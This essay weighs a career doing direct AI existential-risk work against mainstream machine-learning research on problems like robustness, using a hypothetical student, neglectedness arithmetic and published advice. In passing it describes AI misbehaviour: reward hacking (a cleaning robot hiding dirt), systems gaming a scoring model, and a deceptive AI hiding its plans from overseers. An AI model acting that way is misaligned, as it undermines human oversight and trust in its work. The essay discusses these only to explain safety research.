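# Working on near-term machine learning problems or directly on long-term AI risk: the career choice for people who care about the long-term future

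## The choice and the terms used to weigh it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve by training on data, and most current AI is built with it. Some people with a talent for it believe that AI could permanently damage humanity's prospects, and they want their careers to make that less likely. Some of them take jobs devoted to reducing that risk, while others join the ordinary research field and work on faults in today's systems, expecting to do more good from there.

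A hypothetical student who cares about the next few centuries as well as the next few years is finishing a master's degree in late 2026. She has good grades, a couple of publications and three offers. A university offers her a doctorate on robustness, the study of how to keep a system's behaviour steady on inputs unlike its training data. A nonprofit with a staff of fifteen wants her to help test whether AI systems deceive the people who run them. A frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models, wants her as an engineer on the software that its training runs depend on.

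### Kinds of work

Her concern for later centuries is called longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad describe in *Essays on Longtermism* as, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably large and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) include any risk from AI that matters morally as much as extinction, such as the risk that people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines. People can worry about existential risk without being longtermists, since extinction in 2040 would kill everyone alive then. Longtermists see higher stakes because they also count the generations that would never exist.

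Direct work is work whose main aim is to reduce long-term or existential risk from AI, such as the nonprofit's tests for deception. Mainstream machine learning is research and engineering in universities and companies that is not organised around long-term risk. It includes adjacent problems, which are present-day problems, such as robustness, that may also bear on future risk. A vision system that misreads a road sign because of a sticker is a hazard today. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* raises the longer-term concern that a system that behaves safely on familiar inputs may stop doing so on unfamiliar ones. The review also mentions interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms why a model does what it does.

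Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not it makes them safer. A method for training a larger model on the same budget is a clear case. The student's engineering offer is less clear, because software for training runs speeds up everything the company does. Infrastructure jobs of this kind could involve the same daily work at different companies, but Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, judged them differently depending on the employer. He considered them good at a company that concentrates on beneficial AI and close to neutral at one that mostly builds applications. He thought they might do net harm at a company working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks) without a strong commitment to safety.

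These terms overlap because "direct work" is defined by its aim and "capabilities research" by its effect. A technique that a safety team invents to make a model follow instructions can be both. Knowing the employer is not enough to classify the work either, because frontier companies have safety teams and much academic work that bears on existential risk is not labeled as safety research.

### Comparing the offers

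Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. The usual example, given in 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Her counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives saved, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients.

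It is hard to say how much smaller. In an invented example, the student would do 10 units of good at the nonprofit and the runner-up would do 7, which suggests that the student would contribute 3. But if the rejected runner-up would do 4 units of good elsewhere, the student's contribution is 7. If no other applicant was good enough and the post would have stayed empty, it is the full 10. The student cannot look these numbers up, though she can ask the nonprofit what it would do without her.

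The doctoral place would very likely go to somebody else, perhaps somebody with no interest in long-term risk who would pursue different questions. 80,000 Hours rejects the argument that her work at the company does not matter because the training software will exist anyway. Even if only half the apparent harm is truly hers, half of a large harm is still large, and most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming people even when they would come to harm regardless. In its early days, the organisation sometimes offered replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The article apologises for this oversimplification, which its author feared had also put people off organisations where they would have done a great deal of good.

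Neglectedness is how little work a problem already receives, relative to its importance. The idea is that early researchers make the easier discoveries, so the hundredth person on a problem usually adds more than the ten-thousandth. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, but the count is uncertain, with a 90% range of 76 to 536. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI* (2023) gives a higher estimate of about 400 for direct work. An undated reply on Benjamin Todd's newsletter puts the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims nobody wanted them to have) at thousands rather than tens of thousands. These figures cover somewhat different groups, and the last is one insider's impression, but existential risk from AI is probably less neglected than it was.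 A problem may also stay neglected because nobody can see how to make progress on it, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that technical solutions to AI risk could be very hard to find.

Career capital is anything that increases what a person can do later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) divides it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and savings, or "runway", and advises most young people to prioritize building it. The student's offers would each build different kinds. The doctorate would give her a credential that nearly all research leaders hold, and years of practice at setting her own agenda. The company would teach her engineering and pay her enough to save. The nonprofit would introduce her to people who do direct work, though Gleave warned, when the field was much smaller, that internships at labs devoted to beneficial AI often came with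 less mentorship and that work on the subject could be harder to publish.

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a job compared with others who might do it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* makes this precise as a ratio: the person's long-term productivity in the job, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. It then acts as a multiplier:

total impact = (average impact of the option) × (personal fit)

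A parallel formula covers career capital. If the student would be an average tester at the nonprofit but twice as productive as the typical doctoral student, the average value of the nonprofit's job has to be more than twice that of a doctorate for it to be the better choice. The formula also implies that if the company's job does harm on average, an excellent engineer does more harm than a mediocre one.

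### Three reasons for joining the mainstream field

Both the doctorate and the company job could place the student in mainstream machine learning. Friends who favour that tend to give three reasons together: she will get superb training, robustness matters, and the field needs people who think as she does. Each of these could be true without the others, and she would behave differently in the field depending on which one was her reason for entering it.

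If she goes in order to learn, she should leave once she has learned what she came for. Gleave's advice for this case is to give the quality of a doctoral programme more weight than the chance to work on topics she thinks important, because students often change topic after they arrive and gain much from talking to other students. Students are also far more productive at the end of a doctorate than at the beginning, so it may be better to put learning first. On this view the subject of her thesis hardly matters, though Gleave would still have her spend part of her time on beneficial AI, and he admits that researchers disagree about how well ordinary machine learning prepares anyone for it.

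If she goes to graduate school to produce useful results, the subject of her thesis matters more than anything else about it. A robustness method that works only on small image classifiers would make a respectable thesis but be of little use against a system that can plan. The university's prestige matters only to the extent that it helps her do better work.

Influencing colleagues and norms is a different reason to work on near-term problems. *The career and the community*, a 2019 essay, argues that people often owe their influence less to their skills than to their networks and credentials. It attributes the promise of CSET, a policy research centre in Washington, largely to its team's contacts, standing and familiarity with American politics. A student who wants this kind of influence has to stay in the field for a long time and earn respect by her colleagues' existing standards. That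 may mean publishing for years on questions that do nothing to reduce long-term risk, which is a poor plan for anyone who chose the work for its research results.

The student can find out which reason motivates her by asking what would make her quit. A dull supervisor would be a reason to leave if she is there to learn, as would a topic with no bearing on advanced systems if she wants to produce results. Neither problem need matter if she wants to become a professor whom other professors listen to.

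### From about 2015 to late 2026

Around 2015 few people had this choice. A mainstream doctorate was often the practical way in, since so few organisations could hire a student to work directly on long-term risk. Much of the early thinking had come from two institutes, and most of it was theoretical. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Burden et al., the field changed after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, as the book and the success of deep learning drew in talent and money and more researchers began to run experiments on real systems. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016.

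Gleave's guide is dated July 2020 but mentions organisations that came later. It still recommends a doctorate for most would-be researchers and names only a handful of safety-focused places to work. In 2023 the British government set up its own body, now the AI Security Institute, to study the risks of advanced systems. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought frontier companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030.

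By late 2026, the student can work directly on AI risk at companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, or university groups at Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (2026) expects to give away around $1 billion that year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk. Safety jobs remain hard to get, partly because the field is short of managers, according to 80,000 Hours. But the student already has an offer, whereas people who recommended a mainstream career in 2015 were often comparing it with no job in AI safety at all.

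### Who gives the advice

Most published advice on the question comes from a small circle. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded in 2012, is at its centre. On the site where it publishes Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, it claims to have over a million visitors a year and to have changed thousands of careers. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research that 80,000 Hours' readers go on to do. Coefficient Giving says it helped jump-start the field of AI safety and, in a job advertisement for grantmakers, that its biggest bottleneck is people rather than money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, also gives career advice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*, he thinks that early in a career, finding the type of role that suits you matters more than choosing a cause.

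Senior researchers also give career advice, and many of them hire. Gleave was a doctoral student when he wrote his guide and now runs FAR AI, a nonprofit that employs safety researchers. He and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind both reviewed 80,000 Hours' article on the career. The article recommends a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, another reviewer, and discloses in a footnote that he is the author's brother.

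None of this makes the advice wrong, since a funder who sincerely believed in the danger would also pay for research and recruitment. It is more likely that the organisation overlooks some options. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it seldom misses an opening within effective altruism, the movement it grew out of, but often misses good jobs elsewhere. That would tilt its advice towards the student's nonprofit. But the professor offering her the doctorate needs students, and the company needs engineers, so she will not get disinterested advice from them either.

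### Where the positions divide

Advisers who agreed on every definition could still recommend three different places to her. They disagree about whether a robustness result on today's models will hold for far more capable ones, and whether her work's benefits to people alive now should count in the decision. Some think she could shift the field's values, meaning what a research community rewards and treats as good work. Others doubt that such changes last, or that a newcomer can make them. Advisers also disagree about whether a frontier company would use her talent to hasten the danger, and about value drift (a change in her own aims that she would not have endorsed beforehand). They differ on how far she should follow the work she enjoys, and on timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most or all of the work that people do. If she starts the doctorate next autumn,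 she will finish in 2031 at the earliest, too late to influence any decision the companies make in 2029.

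## The case for working directly on long-term risk

The nonprofit that wants the student has fifteen employees, whereas thousands of people around the world study robustness. Supporters of direct work start from that difference. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd judges a problem by its neglectedness, size and solvability. A simple formula shows how much neglectedness could matter.

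### What one more researcher adds

Suppose that an area's total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it:

total progress = w × ln(N)

N is the number of researchers in an area, and the weight w measures how much long-term risk falls for a given percentage increase in N. If two areas have the same w, growing one from 500 researchers to 1,000 reduces long-term risk as much as growing the other from 10,000 to 20,000. Adding one researcher reduces it by w × ln((N + 1)/N), which is very close to w/N unless N is tiny.

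Suppose 1,000 researchers work directly on long-term risk and 20,000 work on an adjacent problem such as robustness. If the two areas matter equally, the student adds w/1,000 in the first and w/20,000 in the second, so she does 20 times as much good in direct work. Robustness would have to matter 20 times as much for the two choices to do equal good.

A factor of 20 is easier to reach than it sounds. Ten per cent more people means 100 newcomers in direct work and 2,000 in robustness, so robustness reaches that factor if its newcomers are as useful per head as those in direct work. Supporters of direct work doubt that a typical robustness researcher does as much about long-term risk as a typical tester of deceptive models, because most robustness researchers are trying to solve other problems, such as making a camera read road signs correctly.

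### Counting the people

The example's round figure of 1,000 is close to the best recent estimate. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. (Control means limiting the damage that misaligned systems can do.) Adding up the staff of known safety organisations gives about 600 people in technical work in 2025 and another 500 in policy, advocacy and similar jobs. That method misses academics who don't describe their work as safety, and it undercounts some groups that do. A member of one Berkeley group thought it had about 18 technical people, but the count listed 10.

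Safety staff at companies are harder to count. In *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in Mint in March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said this was too low but declined to give their own figures. As a count of staff working on long-term risk, however, it may be too high, because it included temporary fellows and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health.

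The break-even factor depends heavily on which count is right. The table keeps the adjacent area at 20,000 people throughout.

| Direct researchers | What the number covers | Factor needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Technical work in 2022, from 80,000 Hours | 67 |
| 600 | Technical staff of safety organisations in 2025 | 33 |
| 1,000 | Alignment and control, the latest figure from 80,000 Hours | 20 |
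| 1,100 | All staff of safety organisations in 2025 | 18 |
| 3,000 | A guess at the low end of "thousands" | 7 |

The figure of 20,000 is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high for a popular topic. CSET estimates that American employers have advertised about 1.6 million AI development jobs since 2010. It is harder to decide where an area ends. If the student's thesis were on a subfield of robustness with 500 people, the formula would favour the thesis unless direct work mattered at least twice as much. A supporter of either career can get a more favourable result by defining that career's area more narrowly.

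### Where the formula fails

Logarithmic progress is an assumption. If progress grew with the square root of N instead, one more person would add w/(2√N), and the break-even factor in the example would fall from 20 to about 4.5. If each new researcher added as much as the last, the factor would be 1 and neglectedness would not matter. Most people who use the argument believe that returns diminish, but it is hard to say how quickly they do in AI safety.

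In very small fields, returns may even increase. A lone researcher has nobody to check her proofs or share her computing bills, so the tenth person in a field might contribute more than the second. At the other extreme, the logarithm never levels off, so the formula doesn't account for problems that researchers have solved or cannot solve.

The formula also leaves out the effect of work in one area on the other. If testers at the nonprofit use a robustness method from a university, its inventor has contributed to both areas. The formula leaves out personal fit too. If the student would be twice as productive in robustness as in testing, perhaps because it interests her more, the factor drops from 20 to 10.

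N also changes over a career. Technical safety work grew by about a fifth a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate, a field of 1,000 people grows to about 2,500 in five years, and the factor falls to 8 if the adjacent area stays the same size. People who train elsewhere first may arrive better prepared, but they miss the benefit of entering direct work now, while the field is smaller.

These corrections mostly shrink the advantage of direct work without removing it. To choose robustness, the student would need some reason to think that it matters several times as much as direct work, or that she is several times better at robustness work. A more serious worry is that N is based on what people say they are working on.

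### Critch's worry about false security

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to telling people who "really care about AI safety" to go into capabilities research, unless they are very junior and want to build up their skills. He made this objection in an email, which its recipient posted with his permission as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* (2018).

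Critch objects to that advice because he fears that people who follow it will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work is relevant to safety. Companies and university departments then fill up with people who are known to be concerned, and everyone around them assumes that somebody is dealing with the problem, though their concern has produced little except reasons to carry on as before. He says his reason is neither of two familiar objections: that such people will speed up dangerous technology, and that they will fail to change their employers' culture and lose heart.

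He had seen this in other fields. Some environmentalists who care about climate change tell themselves they are working on it when they study the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree in a fairly arbitrary ecosystem, though the results are unlikely to apply anywhere that would help. Some political scientists who worry about nuclear war spend their time generalising a voting theorem slightly, and do not expect anybody to use the result.

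Critch reached this judgement by asking the researchers how their work was likely to have an effect. Some answered only that it seemed relevant somehow. Others said that X might help with Y, which might help with Z, which might help with the climate, and added that it was not their job to defend the relevance of their work. He contrasts them with climate scientists who seem to have estimated, at least roughly, their chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the air. He also admires political scientists who start with the outcome they want and work out in detail what would have to happen first.

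The test is whether a researcher has checked her reasons, so even a long shot like the bacterium can pass it. Critch doesn't object to curiosity either, and is happy for society to pay people to study obscure roots. He only wants everyone to agree that the money is for intellectual freedom and development. Otherwise the public gets the wrong idea of which research gaps anyone is seriously trying to fill.

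Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 direct researchers are doing work with no bearing on long-term risk. Then N in the formula is really 600, and a useful newcomer would add w/600. But a student who looks up the published figure will calculate w/1,000 and may decide that the field doesn't need her. Funders and ministers can make the same mistake on a larger scale.

Critch was writing about capabilities research, but his worry may apply even better to adjacent problems. It is easier to believe that robustness research protects humanity than that faster training software does, because robustness appears on most lists of safety topics. The student would fail the test if she said only that robustness is relevant to safety. She would do better if she could say which failure of a far more capable system her method might prevent, and why she expects it to work in that system.

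His evidence is thin, consisting of conversations with an unstated number of researchers in two other fields, and his claim that the habit is extremely common there is an impression. He gives no case in which a government or company did less about a danger because concerned people happened to work nearby. The test also has a weakness, since a clever person can produce a rough estimate to defend almost anything. It can identify people who have never asked how their work would help, but many who have asked and got the answer wrong will pass.

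One reader of the post doubted that self-deception of this kind does much damage to a field. The reader argued that most people are not strategic about their careers, and that a small minority makes most of the important advances in any discipline. If, for illustration, the most strategic 4% of researchers produce 64% of what matters, a field that turned away the other 96% would lose the remaining 36%. This argument assumes that mislabelled work is at worst useless, whereas Critch's whole complaint is that such work does harm.

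### One message for advisers, another for students

Critch ends his email by telling someone who is worried about AI and considering a research career that he does not wish to discourage her from capabilities research. This seems to contradict the rest of the email, but his earlier warning was for people who give career advice.

Critch distinguishes an individual's decision to work in AI from general advice to do so because of how the advice affects people as it spreads. Telling everyone to do AI themselves, so that they are around to make it safe, also tells them that a good person's presence makes a dangerous technology less dangerous. Critch thinks her presence does nothing unless she is doing technical safety research, and that as people get used to having her there, they feel safer than they are. He adds that the same attitude leads people to found new AI companies in new places so that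 they can be near those too, which makes the race worse. Someone who knows she is there to learn doesn't need to believe that her presence makes AI safer, and she can take the same job as long as she is honest about why.

Critch advises her to start by getting into a good graduate school for AI and studying whatever will help her personally understand safety, without worrying yet about whether she is contributing. What she needs to learn may be quite different from what the field needs to discover. Her first papers may have little value to anyone else, but Critch thinks filling gaps in her own understanding is reason enough to write them. He advises her not to claim that they might help with safety.

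She should take the second step only once she knows enough to contribute. She should then turn to research that other people in safety might find insightful and start to think about how her results will affect society.

So Critch's case for direct work allows for several years away from it, and the student could follow his advice by accepting the doctorate. But spending her whole career on robustness and calling it safety work would go against his advice, unless she had good reasons for calling it that. He thought some mainstream topics were more useful than others, and in 2020 he published a ranking of research areas by their value for reducing existential risk.

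Separating learning from producing can go wrong. Some students absorb other people's results very well but are lost when they have to find a problem nobody has written about. They learn to do research by doing it, so a long period of study may leave them no readier to produce research of their own. Critch partly allows for this, since he is content for people to learn by producing things of little value to others.

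Buck Shlegeris, who later helped to found Redwood Research, had a similar doubt about students who try to do both at once. When a fairly good machine learning student asked him which direction to take in AI safety, he replied that he was not sure such students should try to work on it at all. He thought that most of the research they tried to make relevant to safety missed the core difficulties, and that they might have done better to become really good at machine learning and turn to safety later. Someone who broadly sympathised with him made an exception for interpretability, which they thought was worth mastering even without a plan for applying it.

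This is one experienced person's opinion of other people's papers, from a time when the field was much smaller. It also counts against some direct work, because a student who joins a safety group too early can miss the core difficulties just as easily. It counts most strongly against writing a conventional thesis with a paragraph about existential risk in the introduction, a compromise that tempts many students.

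### Getting a post

Jobs working directly on long-term risk are scarce, and a neglected problem is of little use to someone who can't get paid to work on it. People now usually enter the field through a fellowship of a few months under an established researcher. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet together the programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to finish in 2026, at least twice the number of people 80,000 Hours thinks are working on alignment and control. The number of individuals is lower because some fellows attend more than one programme, but the field can hardly absorb them all at its present size.

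This weakens the neglectedness argument, because a person adds w/N only if she makes the field larger. If the number of posts is fixed, N stays the same whoever gets the job, and her counterfactual impact may be much smaller.

Supporters of direct work reply that many places go unfilled. Several fellowships take fewer people than they have room for because too few applicants meet their standard, and employers report the same problem with senior posts. If an outstanding candidate turns down a place, it may stay empty, in which case she gets most of the credit calculated with the formula for taking it. A candidate who is good but not outstanding probably displaces someone similar.

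A few people create new jobs instead of competing for existing ones. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for one of the largest fellowships, says that around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. One respondent to the alumni survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS. By 2025, Apollo had about 19 technical staff.

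According to the same advertisement, the programme has trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A quick review of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships found a similar share, though deciding who counted was subjective. Both figures are less impressive in light of a more detailed breakdown of one group. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of the group were working full time on AI safety within five months, but only 6% had joined a technical safety organisation, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing doctorates and 17% had found no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier company, but nobody who planned to do so had clearly succeeded.

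Those results date from December 2024, and the field has hired many people since. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but successful alumni were much more likely to respond. We also can't tell from any of these figures what the fellows would have done without a fellowship, because programmes this selective would have successful alumni even if they taught them nothing.

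Applicants also give up a good deal of money. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down an engineering job at Amazon at nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with the nonprofit Pivotal at a third of the pay. MATS pays $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing and meals. Someone with savings can live on that while looking for the next position, but someone with debts or children may not be able to take the risk.

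### Too few mentors

In interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders described organisations that had money to hire but too few senior researchers to train anybody, so they wanted recruits who could work almost unsupervised from the start. AI coding tools were strengthening this preference, because beginners often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers notice. Many organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

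w/N is also misleading when supervision is limited. If three people at the nonprofit can supervise and each already has two juniors, a seventh junior takes some of the mentors' attention away from the other six, so her contribution in the first year could be negative. An ordinary employer with plenty of managers can train her without taking anything away from safety research, and companies give their engineers practice on large codebases that short fellowships rarely offer. Frontier companies also tend to use their existing engineers to fill the jobs that put safety methods into products.

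But hiring managers said they most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, and a mainstream career is a poor way to get either. One complained that every professor calls his students brilliant. A student who does a doctorate under someone safety researchers don't know gets a credential but no such recommendation, unless she also arranges a joint project or a summer placement with them.

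Not everyone needs long training, either. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. It quotes a rough test for research engineers from Google DeepMind's safety team, which says that anyone who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and whose interests match the team's, is probably worth interviewing. The student has two publications and may well pass this test. The people who made her an offer also know how much supervision they can give, so she can ask them who would mentor her and how many others that person already mentors.

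### Direct work that misses the point

Critch's question is as awkward for the nonprofit as for the university. AI safety researchers disagree strongly about what will work, and 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that whatever they choose, some colleagues will probably think it useless. Some researchers think certain strategies increase the danger. An organisation founded to reduce existential risk can still spend years on its own equivalent of tree roots, and its staff may find this harder to admit than academics would, because they took the job for the mission.

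In the discussion under Critch's post, one commenter argued that most existing safety work had this problem. Researchers either built prototypes of safe systems with current techniques, which later techniques would make obsolete, or looked for flaws that exist only in particular kinds of system. The commenter compared this to the programming language C, whose way of storing text has for decades caused security holes that a whole industry works to find. Somebody in the 1980s who wanted secure computers might have done more good by promoting a different language. The commenter thought that a safety-minded researcher should perhaps improve ordinary machine learning instead, for example by getting systems to learn from less data, so that people could teach them human values from fewer examples.

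Another participant replied that for most of the properties one would want in a safer kind of AI, researchers were still looking for any approach with a hope of working, so it was too early to choose one and rally people around it. Critch's test also applies to the proposal. Systems that learn from less data are more capable in every other respect too, and the commenter who made the proposal acknowledged arguments on both sides. That commenter did explain how the work might help, which many people with "safety" in their job titles have not done.

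Direct work has one advantage here. The nonprofit exists to reduce the risk, so evidence that a project doesn't do so is a reason to stop it. A university will award the student her doctorate for a sound thesis whether or not it reduces any long-term risk, and her supervisor has no reason to raise the matter. The advantage is real only if the nonprofit's managers actually abandon projects that fail, which the student can find out before she accepts. She might ask them which decisions their tests for deception are supposed to change, whether any company has ever delayed or altered a model because of one, and which project they last abandoned. If they have no answers, she could learn more at the university, where she could be open about being there to learn.

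## The case for entering mainstream machine learning through related present-day problems

The professor could also defend the doctorate as useful in itself. Many faults that would make a very capable AI system dangerous already occur in weaker ones, and mainstream researchers can study them without holding any view about the long-term future. On this argument, the student should join them and help make this work respectable. Advocates of the strategy have been listing suitable problems since about 2015, and Jacob Steinhardt worked on three of the lists.

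### Problems for ordinary researchers

Steinhardt wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) for his fellow researchers while he was a doctoral student in machine learning. He thought that AI deserved at least as much care as engineers put into a bridge, and that his field had no good methods for taking such care. Nobody could easily tell why a model made a particular prediction, or where else it would work. He cited a program for recognising names in text that scored 92% on one dataset and 58% on a similar-looking one.

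More tentatively, he thought that highly capable AI would need precautions that bridges don't. A system that learns false facts makes bad predictions, which give it a chance to find its mistake, but if it learns the wrong values, it may never encounter anything that corrects them. He concluded that it is easier to improve an AI's capabilities than its goals.

Steinhardt proposed five kinds of research that could start at once. Researchers could design systems that learn people's values, so that programmers don't have to write them down. They could study how to learn from poor evidence, since people often act against their own values. They could also look for ways to specify what a system should do and prove that it does it, make its reasoning easier to inspect, and investigate specific dangers such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. He expected much of this work to improve existing systems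 too, which would give researchers who doubted the long-term danger a reason to do it.

The next list, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), was more practical. It covered only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper with researchers at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley.

The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes five problems. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, illustrated most of them with a cleaning robot in a podcast interview, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016). A robot told only to move a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. If its goal is to see as little dirt as possible, it may shut its eyes or push the mess into a closet, and researchers call this reward hacking. A robot that asked its owner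 about every object before throwing it out would never make a mistake, but nobody would buy it. The robot has to infer from a few answers what the owner would have said about everything else, a problem known as scalable oversight.

Safe exploration means learning without doing damage, as a child has to learn about stoves without getting burned. The fifth problem, distributional shift, occurs when a system receives unfamiliar inputs. The student would study this problem in her doctorate. Amodei had seen speech recognisers work very well for Americans without strong accents in quiet surroundings, but fail badly with other accents or background noise.

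Amodei found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on machines cleverer than people thought-provoking, but he believed researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems they were already building. He thought this would better prepare them for stranger cases if those ever arose. His co-author Chris Olah, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground the concerns in real machine learning research.

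They had judged their audience well, if Ariel Conn's experience is typical. Conn, who introduced the podcast, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. Speakers kept insisting that nobody should discuss long-term dangers, but when they discussed their own research, they talked about control, transparency and bias, which are also long-term concerns.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, asked for more. They sorted the work into four areas:

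- robustness, or withstanding attacks and rare events
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and hidden behaviour
- alignment, or getting systems to pursue values that are hard to write down
- external safety, which uses machine learning against dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks.

Steinhardt was again a co-author. Most research on attacks assumed that an attacker could make only tiny changes to an image. Real attackers don't need to be subtle, so the group wanted defences against obvious changes and against attacks nobody had described in advance. Its other requests included tests with rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down, and models that report their confidence accurately. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days to which a model gives a 70% chance of rain.

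Supporters of this strategy argue that safety work should start early. A report for the American defence department found that people make about 75% of the most critical decisions about a system's safety early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to keep up with a competitor, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that early design mistakes can have serious consequences. The strategy also assumes that a safety method from 2021 will fit whatever systems people build later, and the cases give less support to that assumption.

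### Hendrycks's plan for a larger field

Dan Hendrycks explained his reasoning for the 2021 list in comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He thought that leaving its many problems unsolved would mean unsafe systems, and that solving them all would take thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism movement could provide. He wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and the field to take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. He also thought that good systems depend on many small improvements, and he did not believe that a few people with pure intentions could make enough of them.

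Hendrycks thought that research agendas devoted only to AGI would never attract the thousands of researchers needed, because most academics and many researchers in industry would refuse to consider them. He preferred to win people over with interesting problems rather than philosophical arguments, and to make safety work prestigious. Researchers who had never worried about extinction could then choose a safety problem for the same reasons they would choose any other.

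Hendrycks also thought that researchers needed to start with dangers they could already see. If they would not deal with existing risks, it would be even harder to interest them in unprecedented ones. He therefore told people in AI safety to stop sneering at colleagues who studied problems such as adversarial attacks, which matter now and may matter more later. He also told them to welcome excellent researchers who had no interest in effective altruism or its online forums.

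The neglectedness argument for direct work is based on what the student adds as one more researcher, while Hendrycks's argument also includes the contributions of the people she brings with her. If there were 30,000 machine learning researchers and a third of them took up safety problems, each doing only a twentieth as much about long-term risk as a direct researcher, together they would do as much as 500 direct researchers, ignoring diminishing returns. On the same assumptions, a student who attracted 20 colleagues from topics irrelevant to long-term risk would add the equivalent of one direct researcher, on top of her own work.

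A doctoral student's influence doesn't include colleagues who would have joined anyway, and few doctoral students attract as many as 20 people. The argument from recruiting others is much stronger for a professor who supervises students for thirty years, or for someone like Hendrycks who writes the list that others work from. It favours the doctorate mainly as a step towards one of those positions. It also depends on recruits changing what the field rewards.

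Recruiting on this scale also makes choosing the wrong problem more harmful, because thousands of people may end up making AI more capable without making it safer. In a later series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author estimated how far progress on each problem would also improve general capabilities. They recommended research on honesty, which requires a model to assert only what it believes. They were warier of truthfulness, which also requires the model to be right, because a model that is right more often is more capable.

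### Keeping existential risk implicit

Hendrycks could explain how the problems he worked on bore on existential risk. Developers often train a system to pursue a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as the score a second model gives its answers. A powerful system that searches for high scores may find bad answers that the second model rates highly, much as an attacker finds an image that an image-recognition system misidentifies. The scoring model therefore has to withstand attack, which is a reason to study adversarial robustness now. Honesty matters because a deceptive system could hide its plans until people could no longer stop it.

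The 2021 paper explained the link between such scorers and adversarial robustness but discussed existential risk much less openly. Hendrycks told the newsletter that the group had avoided terms such as "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, and had left existential risks implicit, hinted at them or written of "permanent catastrophe". He said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection, the automatic spotting of unusual events, might reveal engineered microorganisms or deceptive AI.

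One objection is that this was not candid. A researcher who spends five years on anomaly detection to make hospitals safer may resent learning that the people who interested her in the topic had a further purpose and had expected her to dismiss it. In 2018 Critch complained about people who claimed that their work was relevant to safety without checking, whereas Hendrycks had worked out the relevance and played it down. Both practices give outsiders a false idea of which researchers are pursuing which goals.

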